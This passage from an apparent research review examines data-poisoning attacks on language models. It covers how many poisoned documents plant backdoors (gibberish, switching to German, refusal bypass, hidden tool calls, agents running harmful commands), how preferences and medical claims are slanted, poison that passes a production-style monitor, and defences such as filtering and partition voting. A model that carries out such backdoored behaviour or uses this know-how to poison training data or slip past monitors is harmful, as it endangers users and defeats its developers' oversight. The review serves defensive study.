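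They added 50 such examples to a training set of about 67,000 sentences, a poison rate of 0.07%. The classifier then labelled 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. When the examples kept the film's title, the figure was 100%. Accuracy on other sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points in either case.

These examples are hidden from a search but do not really look correct. Some in the paper are garbled complaints labeled positive, which a careful reader would probably reject. The poison is more convincing in a second experiment. Wallace and colleagues trained a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negatively about a certain phone. The poisoned comments needed no labels and were mostly fluent complaints about other products. With 150 of them, nearly 20% of what the model wrote about the phone was negative.

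The researchers did not know the victim's weights, but they assumed the same type of network. They argued that an attacker could usually guess the type, which is plausible for language models because nearly all use similar designs.

### Teaching a response that appears nowhere in the data

In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues applied gradient matching to pretraining. They wanted a model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response when neither was in its training data. They call this indirect data poisoning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) studied indirect poisoning of models that reason step by step.

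The method was meant as a defense that would let the publisher of a dataset plant the secret, then test other companies' models to find out which had trained on the data. Planting the prompt and response directly works better, but a company can stop its model from repeating training text word for word.

The secret is made of random tokens. The researchers computed the gradient that would teach a model the response, then searched for other text whose gradient points in the same direction. Because tokens are discrete, they adjusted the probability of each possible token at each position and picked actual tokens at the end. They scattered copies of the resulting text through the training data, where the copies made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights from scratch.

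To test a model, the researchers gave it the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the response was among its 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so the chance of a random hit is 20/49,136, or about 0.04%, and even a few hits are strong evidence. For the largest model, the probability of scoring that well by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵.

That number measures how certain the publisher can be that the model trained on the data. It isn't an attack success rate, because a token can be among the top 20 predictions without the model ever writing it. The paper does show a model producing the secret response, but an attacker who wanted a harmful answer every time would need a stronger effect than the test requires.

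Poison prepared on one model worked on models that started from different random weights and on models of other sizes. Poison prepared on the largest model worked better on the smallest model than poison prepared on a model of the smallest size. But the researchers always used the victim's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so they do not know whether the attack would work with a different one.

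A bigger weakness is that the poisoned text is gibberish. A standard quality classifier rated all of it low quality, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web pages removes almost all random-looking poison. Someone who posted this text on the web would be unlikely to get it into a carefully filtered training set. An intruder who broke into a storage account and added it to data that had already been filtered would have a much better chance.

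## How far a small poisoned share shifts a model

The poison rate alone is a poor guide to how much poisoning affects a model. The gibberish in *Winter Soldier* made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and still changed what the models predicted. In another experiment, the backdoor failed even though poison made up 49% of the training examples.

### Averages move slowly, rare cases quickly

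Write *P* for the clean data and *Q* for the poison. A training set with poison rate ε is a mixture of the two, (1 − ε)*P* + ε*Q*. The average of anything measured on it is

(1 − ε) × clean average + ε × poison average = clean average + ε × (poison average − clean average)

If a share ε of the records is poisoned, the average shifts by ε times the gap between the poisoned records' average and the clean records' average. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records with an average stay of 5 days. Adding one fake record of a 10-day stay raises the average by about 0.0005 days. A fake 50,000-day stay would roughly double the average, but anyone who looks at the data will find it.

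Each training step also averages the changes computed from the examples in a batch and adjusts the weights by the result. A tiny share of poison therefore does little to the model's behaviour on typical inputs unless each poisoned example contributes a very large change.

But poison about one phrase mainly competes with clean data about the same phrase. If a share *p* of the clean documents contain the phrase and every poisoned document does, the poisoned share of the documents with the phrase is

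ε / (ε + (1 − ε)*p*)

The table shows this share for two corpora with the same number of poisoned documents. The second corpus has ten times as much clean data.

| What the poison is about | Share of clean documents that mention it | Poisoned share of those that mention it, ε = 0.001% | The same, ε = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 10% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| A well-known company | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
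| An obscure product | 0.001% | 50% | 9% |
| An invented phrase | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A typical backdoor trigger is an invented phrase. Adding clean data does not dilute this kind of poison, because none of the clean data contains the phrase. The model still has to see the poison often enough to learn from it, so the number of poisoned examples can matter even when their share of the training data does not. Clean data is more of an obstacle to an attacker who wants to change how a model describes a well-known company, because much of that data probably mentions the company too.

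### General errors in older classifiers

An attacker who wants a model to fail in general has to change its behaviour on typical inputs. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much damage the worst possible attacker could do to a developer who filters the data before training. The attacker knows all the clean data and the training method, and can add examples but not change existing ones. The developer discards examples that are too far from the average of their class and trains a support vector machine on the rest.

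The mixture leads to an upper limit on the damage. For any given weights, the average loss cannot exceed

clean loss + ε × (largest loss on any example that passes the filter)

Here ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The attacker's best choice is the most harmful example that the filter still accepts, and a good filter accepts nothing very harmful. Steinhardt and colleagues computed the limit on the damage for several datasets and built an attack that often came close to it.

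Two image classifiers, one distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and the other dogs from fish, held up well. Even with 30% poisoned data added, their error was at most 4% in every attack tested. A model that distinguished positive from negative film reviews on the website IMDB did much worse. Adding 3% poisoned data raised its error from 12% to 23%. That increase of 11 percentage points is more than three times the error of about 3% that, in theory, no learner can rule out at this poison rate.

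The 1s and 7s lie far apart, so a harmful example looks out of place. A review can draw on thousands of words, most of which are unrelated to the reviewer's opinion, so the attacker has many ways to build a harmful example that passes the filter. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) likewise attributes the vulnerability of the IMDB data to the poor separation between its two classes.

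The filter in these tests also had the unrealistic advantage of knowing the true average of each class. When it had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, 30% poison shifted them enough to raise the error on the digits to 40%. A follow-up, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), presents three attacks that got past a broad range of such filters on the IMDB reviews and the Enron dataset.

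### A power law for lost quality

These results are for simple classifiers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage to language models. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text with varying amounts of poison. Some of the poison was gibberish and some was text that switched from English to French. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same design and training schedule.

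They compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 20 is like having to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. The lost quality is

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If poison raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, Δ is 0.05. In the experiments, Δ was roughly *C* × ε*ᵃ*, where ε counts tokens and *a* was not a whole number. Both *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and in the course of training. (The largest model's listed training budget is about twice what the formula for the other sizes gives, so part of its difference may come from longer training.)

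A fractional power is surprising because smooth theory predicts that *a* is 2. Imagine a model with a single weight *θ*. Its loss is *θ*² on clean data, which is lowest at 0, and (*θ* − 10)² on poison, which is lowest at 10. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε)*θ*² + ε(*θ* − 10)²

and the minimum is at *θ* = 10ε. The weight moves in proportion to the poison rate, but the clean loss rises only to 100ε², because a curve is flat at its lowest point. With 1% poison the clean loss rises by 0.01, and with 0.1% it rises by 0.0001. Halder and colleagues prove that the same thing generally happens in models with many weights, provided that the loss functions are smooth and the clean optimum is a proper minimum in every direction.

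Heavy-tailed data can break this rule. In such data, rare examples with extreme values carry a good part of the information. A learner can protect itself by capping the influence of any one example at some level *τ*. A low cap throws away clean information, and a high one lets poison do more harm. Suppose the error from lost information shrinks like *τ*^(−β) as the cap rises, while the error from poison grows like ε*τ*^γ. The best cap keeps the two errors about equal, which happens when

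*τ* = ε^(−1/(β + γ))

Both errors are then proportional to ε^(β/(β + γ)). The loss grows with the square of the error, so *a* = 2β/(β + γ). If β and γ are equal, *a* is 1 instead of 2.

Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model, which they could solve exactly, where the power *a* depends on how much clean data there is for each thing the model has to learn. For one type of heavy-tailed data, *a* is 1 when everything has ample clean data and 0.5 when each thing has only a few clean examples. In the second case, a single poisoned example can dominate what the model learns about its subject, much like the poison about an invented phrase.

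The value of *a* makes a large difference when there is little poison. If the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 when *a* is 2, by 100 when *a* is 1, and by only 10 when *a* is 0.5.

This explanation is less certain for the language models. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, because the weights that barely affect the loss have not yet settled, and poison can move those weights furthest. They call this a modelling hypothesis, and they found the heavy-tailed pattern it requires in one model with 168 million weights. They also warn that the power law may not hold for very small poison rates. Their own rates were higher than those in most backdoor research.

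Even if the law held, people who post on the web would pose only a minor threat of general damage to a model. If *a* were 1, reducing the poisoned share from 1% to 0.001% would cut the lost quality a thousandfold.

### 250 documents in 72 models

Backdoors can work with a much smaller share of poisoned data. Earlier pretraining experiments usually held that share constant, for example at 0.1%, which would require an enormous number of poisoned documents for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues instead held the number of poisoned documents constant in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

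Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they spread 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

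The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers let it continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably broken.

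With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size and amount of clean data tested, and by the end of training the increase was over 200. It also succeeded with 500 documents but failed with 100. The experiments included no counts between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this backdoor is somewhere in that range.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. Poisoning the larger model at the older rate of 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

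Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden the effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the text help to rule this out, because the amount of clean text varied fourfold while model size stayed the same, and the result hardly changed. The last row of the first table suggests the same outcome, since clean documents do not contain the trigger and so do not train the model to unlearn the response.

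### Changing the mixture

Full training runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming training from saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German.

The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained poison and how much of each batch was poisoned. Attack success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of the rate. But when poison filled a larger part of each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples to succeed. The researchers suspect that a model must encounter poison in a certain number of separate training steps, so 50 examples in one batch would have less effect than 50 spread across 50 batches. An outsider's poisoned documents would normally be scattered across batches,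 so the attack would need fewer of them.

The researchers also took copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through its original training, and trained each one on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, however much clean text they had already seen. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took roughly 4,000 poisoned examples. The figure of 250 therefore does not hold across the paper's own experiments.

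The backdoor was hard to notice in ordinary use. A poisoned Pythia model's scores on eight standard tests were within one percentage point of the original's. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German, but this became rare as clean training continued.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They fitted this formula to the results:

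attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the poison count. According to the formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The count is therefore nearly constant, but not quite. The researchers caution that slightly different data could produce a different formula.

GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave a similar result for the switch to German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

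The learning rate, or step size, made a bigger difference than the clean data. With 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. An outside attacker would not know the learning rate, so they could not calculate the number needed in advance.

### Fading under clean training

The German backdoor in Pythia slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone. All the models switched to German almost every time at the start, but their backdoors then weakened at different rates depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger later on. Because they had only three such comparisons, the researchers drew no conclusion about which mixtures make a backdoor last longest.

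In fine-tuning, when all the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards could bring the attack's success rate close to zero. The result with 250 documents came from runs where the poison was spread over the whole of training, so an attacker's documents would probably have less effect if they all happened to come early.

The researchers did not put the 72 models through the stages after pretraining that turn a model into an assistant. A small simulation of those stages on other models removed most of the German backdoor.

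The behaviours were also simple. Writing gibberish and changing language are easy to learn and measure before a model can follow instructions. Anthropic, which took part in the work, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data.

### More complicated behaviour

Experiments published in September and October 2026 suggest that it often does. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. The researchers put 250 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. After post-training, the attack success rate was 0% for every model, whether the trigger was a rare phrase or an ordinary one.

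The attack worked better in a run with a poison rate of 0.1%. Its success rate was 0.2% after pretraining and between 20% and 24% after the later stages. This measure is generous because it counts an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works. Each result comes from a single training run.

This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, who tested a different behaviour straight after pretraining. The documents may also have been much shorter. If the poison rates count tokens, as seems likely from the numbers, 250 documents contained only about 45,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount in the earlier experiment.

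*SilentCall* (2026) comes closer to a replication, although it deals with fine-tuning. The backdoor makes an agent secretly use one of its tools. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They considered the backdoor installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. That is more than ten times the number that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning tests, so this is weaker evidence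 that it does not matter.

*SilentCall* also found an upper limit on how much poisoned data an attacker can usefully add. When there was more poisoned data than clean data, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which would reveal the backdoor.

The way an attacker builds the poison can matter as much as the amount. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* compares several ways of planting a backdoor in a model with 3 billion weights, all through the same task of judging the sentiment of social media posts. Two of the methods worked at least 99% of the time with 100 poisoned examples, while three others worked less than 8% of the time even with 200. The differences shrank as the researchers added more poison.

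### Slanting what a model believes

An attacker who wants a model to favour a company or a false medical claim has to compete with any clean data on the subject. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many web comments reach a training set, also trained models to test what effect those comments would have.

The researchers chose three pairs of competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, and for each pair wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side for reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 of these into the training data, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. They used the other 20 to test how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped, where 50% means no preference.

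The largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, scored 52.5% after clean pretraining. It scored 63.7% with 0.001% poison, 71.2% with 0.01%, and 71.5% with 0.1%, so the last tenfold increase in poison added only 0.3 percentage points.

Graf and colleagues report only poison rates, but the absolute amounts are easy to work out, because each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight. This makes it possible to compare models of very different sizes that saw nearly the same amount of poison:

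| Weights | Poison rate (tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

After pretraining, the amount of poison predicts the shift much better than its share of the training data does. The larger model in each comparison saw about 11 times as much clean text, but this hardly protected it, which is a little surprising because plenty of real web pages mention Boeing and Airbus. One possible reason is that few of those pages compare the two companies directly, so less of the clean text counteracted the poison. Another is that the larger model learned more from each example, which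 made up for the dilution. These runs cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Instruction tuning on clean chat and safety data then removed much of the effect. In this post-training stage, a model learns to follow requests from example answers. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. For the model with 1.3 billion weights, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, which is hard to distinguish from none with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

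In most runs the poison looked like a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Questions and answers without labels shifted the pretrained models almost as much, but after instruction tuning they had no visible effect on the largest model.

These scores also only compare probabilities. A model that assigns a slightly higher probability to "Boeing is safer" than to "Airbus is safer" may still give a balanced answer when a user asks about the two.

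### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues studied a more dangerous kind of false belief in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% when 0.001% of the training data was misinformation. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

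An increase of 4.8% is modest compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, but this attack needs no trigger, so any patient or doctor who asks about the subject could get a harmful answer. Even a small increase would matter if enough people relied on the model. The researchers used prompts designed to provoke harmful completions, so the increase could be different in everyday use. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, also considers the use of only one training dataset a significant limitation.

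### A dialect as the trigger

An attack that affects only some users falls between a slanted belief and a backdoor. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with prompts in African American Vernacular English, each paired with an answer that repeated a hostile stereotype.

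With about 1% poison, or roughly 40 examples in a dataset of about 4,000, a model with 1 billion weights gave markedly more toxic answers to prompts in that dialect, while its answers to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little. The calculation at the start suggests a likely explanation. If the clean instructions contained little of the dialect, the model would have learned most of what fine-tuning taught it about answering such prompts from the poison. People who write in the dialect would unknowingly trigger the behaviour, and a developer who tested the model only in standard English would miss it.

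### The results side by side

The table gives the main results. Where a study reports only a rate or only a count, the other figure is a rough estimate, or a dash if the published numbers do not allow one.

| Study | Attacker's aim | Model | Poison rate | Poison count | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | General errors | Support vector machine for film reviews | 3% of the number of clean examples | – | Error rises from 12% to 23% |
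| Halder and colleagues | General loss of quality | 135 million to 1.3 billion weights | Varied, by tokens | – | Loss grows as a fractional power of the rate |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion weights | 0.00016–0.0035% of tokens | 250 documents | Works at every size; 100 documents fail |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | German after a trigger | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.05–9% of examples | 50–90 examples | Success rate passes 80% |
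| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Harmful action by an agent | 600 million to 4 billion weights | 0.00005–0.0003%, probably of tokens | 250 documents | 0% success |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden use of a tool | 4 billion weights | Up to 49% of examples | Fewer than 750 examples | Never installs; common from about 1,000 |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | 1.3 billion weights | 0.001% of tokens | About 10,000 short comments | +11.2 points, then +2.3 after instruction tuning |
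| Alber and colleagues | False medical claims | Language model | 0.001% of the training data | – | Harmful completions rise by 4.8% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Toxic answers to one dialect | 1 billion weights | 1% of examples | About 40 examples | Markedly more toxic answers to that dialect |

No single threshold fits these results. The gibberish backdoor worked in the largest model when 0.00016% of the training data was poisoned, while the agent backdoor succeeded at most 24% of the time with 0.1% poisoned. For any one backdoor, the number of poisoned examples is a better threshold than their share of the data, but the number needed ranges from a few dozen to about a thousand in fine-tuning alone. In other kinds of training, replacing 1,000 images was enough to redirect six of ten chosen pictures, and attacks on preference data have needed from 0.3% to 5% of the comparisons.

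The last column also mixes different measures. An attack success rate of 80% means a model misbehaves in four out of five tests. A shift of 11 points in Graf and colleagues' test means the model favours one of two prepared sentences more often. Halder and colleagues measure a loss of quality, which involves no particular wrong answer. Deciding only whether each attack "worked" would require a different cut-off for each measure, and the choice of cut-offs would largely determine the threshold.

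The estimate of about 190,000 attempts to place comments on web pages is for an attacker who needs 250 documents. Shifting the preferences of the model with 1.3 billion weights by 11 points took about 10,000 comments, which would require about 8 million attempts at the same inclusion probability of 0.13%. Instruction tuning would then undo most of the shift.

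## Whether filtering and further training remove poison

A developer whose dataset may contain poison can search for it before training, limit its influence during training, try to remove its effect with further training, or test the finished model for signs of it. Li and colleagues similarly sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training, in their survey of models that handle both pictures and text.

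### Searching the data for outliers

The simplest filter, used in the tests by Steinhardt and colleagues, discards examples that lie too far from the average. Spectral methods look for a group of examples that are unusual in the same way. When poisoned examples share a trigger, the features that a trained network computes for them tend to shift in the same direction. The defender finds the direction in which the features vary most across the dataset, measures how far along it each example lies, and removes the most extreme ones.

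Suppose each example has 768 features, which vary independently with a variance of 1, and the trigger moves poisoned examples by 6 units in one direction. A clean example's squared distance from the average is about 768, give or take 39, and a poisoned example's is only 36 higher. Distance alone hardly separates the two. But if the poison rate is ε, the variance in the trigger's direction is

1 + ε(1 − ε) × 6²

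When 5% of the examples are poisoned, the variance is 2.7 in one direction and about 1 in every other. The defender can easily find that direction, and most poisoned examples lie well away from the clean ones along it.

With 0.001% of the examples poisoned, the variance is only 1.0004, which is too small to distinguish from chance differences between directions. Real text also varies in many ways unrelated to poisoning, such as language and subject, and the search will mostly find those.

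Some poison does not stand out even at high rates. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that none of 11 data-level defences, including spectral methods, reliably removed, although some of these defences caught standard attacks. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. Such monitors are one of several defences Anthropic uses.

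### Why larger datasets are harder to search

Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a backdoor takes about the same number of documents however large the dataset is, poisoned documents get harder to find as datasets grow. Suppose a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents and a reviewer reads 10,000 documents at random. The reviewer has a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document if the dataset has a million documents, but only a 0.25% chance if it has a billion.

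An automatic filter can read everything, but it makes mistakes. This is what happens if it catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones:

| Documents in the dataset | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 248 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 billion | 248 | 1 million | 0.025% |

A developer won't read a million flagged documents to find 248 poisoned ones, but could discard them all and lose only 0.1% of the data. The loss matters more if the false alarms fall mainly on one kind of text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning that large-scale filters can erase the experiences of marginalised people.

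The poison that the filter misses is a bigger problem. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that filters need to catch nearly everything, because a small amount of poison is enough. If a filter catches 90% of the poison, the attacker has to plant ten times as much. That is an obstacle for someone posting comments on the web, who would need about 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000 to get 250 documents included. It does not affect an intruder who adds documents after the filter has run.

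Zhang and colleagues expect filters for improbable text to catch some gibberish, and toxicity filters to catch some harmful answers. They expect most filters to miss fluent English that recommends one printer over another. They did not test these predictions, but they fit Graf and colleagues' finding that rewriting removed random characters and kept opinions.

### Voting by models that see different data

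Some defences do not try to identify the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, propose a training method that guarantees a classifier's answer as long as the number of poisoned examples stays below a calculable limit. It works in three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many separate groups, called shards.
2. The developer trains one model on each shard.
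3. All the models classify each new input, and the most common answer wins.

An added example enters only one shard, so it can change only one model and one vote. Suppose 700 of 1,000 models classify a picture as a stop sign and 300 classify it as a speed-limit sign. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 400 by two. After 199 poisoned examples, "stop sign" still leads by 501 to 499, and the 200th would produce a tie.

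Adding up to 199 examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain, and neither can deleting up to 199. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one shard and the new version may appear in another, so the guarantee covers only 99 altered examples. The developer does not need to know whether the data is already poisoned. If an attacker had added up to 199 examples to the dataset that produced the 700 to 300 vote, training without them would have given the same answer.

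The rule that assigns an example to a shard must depend only on that example. If it depended on the example's position in the dataset, a single insertion could move everything after it into different shards. Training must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sort each shard and fix the random seed. Sorting removes any effect of the order in which the data arrives, which rules out the simplest data-ordering attacks.

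According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the models if they were trained without poisoned data.

More shards allow a larger lead, but each model then has less to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs:

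| Images | Models | Training images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half of the test images are sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | – |

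(The last row has no figure because the vote was wrong on more than half of the test images.)

The method works well for digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. For photographs, the best guarantee covers nine changes among 50,000 images, or 0.018%, and accuracy is about 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary model. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 500 of these photographs in their main test, far more than the guarantee covers, though the vote might still withstand such an attack.

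A second version of the method does much better against attackers who can change only labels. Every model can learn from all the images without their labels, and uses the labels only for its own shard. With 1,000 models, the vote was right on 89% of the photographs, and on half of them, 392 false labels (about 0.8% of the total) could not have changed the result. This version suits a developer who collects its own pictures and pays contractors to label them. In the earlier example where 10% of workers collude, a panel of five workers per item lets through false labels on 0.9% of items, so the two defences together would nearly cover that case.

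### The price for a large language model

A much better guarantee may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to answer well, a dataset of *N* examples can withstand only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If so, partition aggregation with the most efficient possible learner is within a constant factor of the best defence. A language model needs an enormous amount of text to be useful, so *N*/*n* is small.

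The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion weights and used about 260 billion tokens of text. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents couldn't change an answer, the developer would need a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models even if they all agreed. If 500 models shared the text equally, each would get 520 million tokens, which is enough for only 26 million weights by the rule of 20 tokens per weight.

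The 500 small models have 13 billion weights between them, so running them all would take about as much computing power as running the original, and training them would take far less than training the original. But a model with 26 million weights is much too small to be a useful assistant, and a vote among 500 of them would not fix that.

Like panels of workers, the models would have no majority for a written answer such as an essay. They could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would then have to hold for every token.

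### Poison that outlasts post-training

If ordinary post-training on clean data removed poison, developers would have a defence that required no extra work. Fendley and colleagues call an attack's ability to survive further training its persistence. Some results already described are encouraging. The German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments faded under clean training, and instruction tuning removed most of the preference for one company that Graf and colleagues had planted.

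Zhang and colleagues studied persistence directly. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The models then went through two standard stages of post-training. In the first, they imitated good answers, and in the second, they learned from preference data through DPO. The researchers tested four attacks separately, and three had a measurable effect afterwards:

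- A trigger still made the models write gibberish, in up to 100% of tests. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as normally as clean ones.
- Another backdoor was meant to make a model repeat its private instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, it revealed more than a well-known handwritten prompt could extract from clean models.
- An attack without a trigger made the models prefer certain products and false facts, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas.

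The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make a model answer harmful requests, did not measurably increase unsafe answers, but the trigger often made the models write incoherently. The researchers suspect that the models were not capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer, since they had trained on only about 5% of the data normally used for models of this design. The attack's failure may therefore be due as much to weak models as to effective safety training.

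This work is best known for finding that poison persists at a rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens here. That finding applies only to the gibberish backdoor, the only attack the researchers tested at lower rates. The other attacks used 100 million poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could place that many through Wikipedia alone, but like Hershkovitz they misread the 6.5% estimate by Carlini and colleagues as a share of Wikipedia's tokens.

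The persistence of the false preferences also seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' results at the same poison rate. The two groups used different comparisons, poison and post-training data, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the apparent conflict.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones survive post-training. Developers would then know how well their own post-training removes poison without having to extrapolate from small models.

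### A backdoor that appears only after further training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies a more dangerous backdoor, one meant to make an agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and kept all later data clean. They also added a third stage to the two in Zhang and colleagues' work. This was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised computer tasks and a program checked its results.

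They compared two kinds of trigger. One was an artificial string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. These were the attack success rates at the end of all three stages:

| Weights | Artificial trigger | Ordinary trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
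| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

(The rates of 20% to 24% in the previous section came from a single run with the artificial trigger.)

The later stages hardly weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the artificial trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

The first stage of clean training made the backdoor visible by teaching the model the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Success rates were low straight after pretraining because, without that format, the model could not yet act on what it had learned from the poison. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would probably have missed the backdoor.

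The 92.7% figure counts a success if any one of 32 attempts works, so the chance per attempt could be as low as 8%. That is still a serious risk for an agent that handles the same kind of request every day. Without the trigger, the models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

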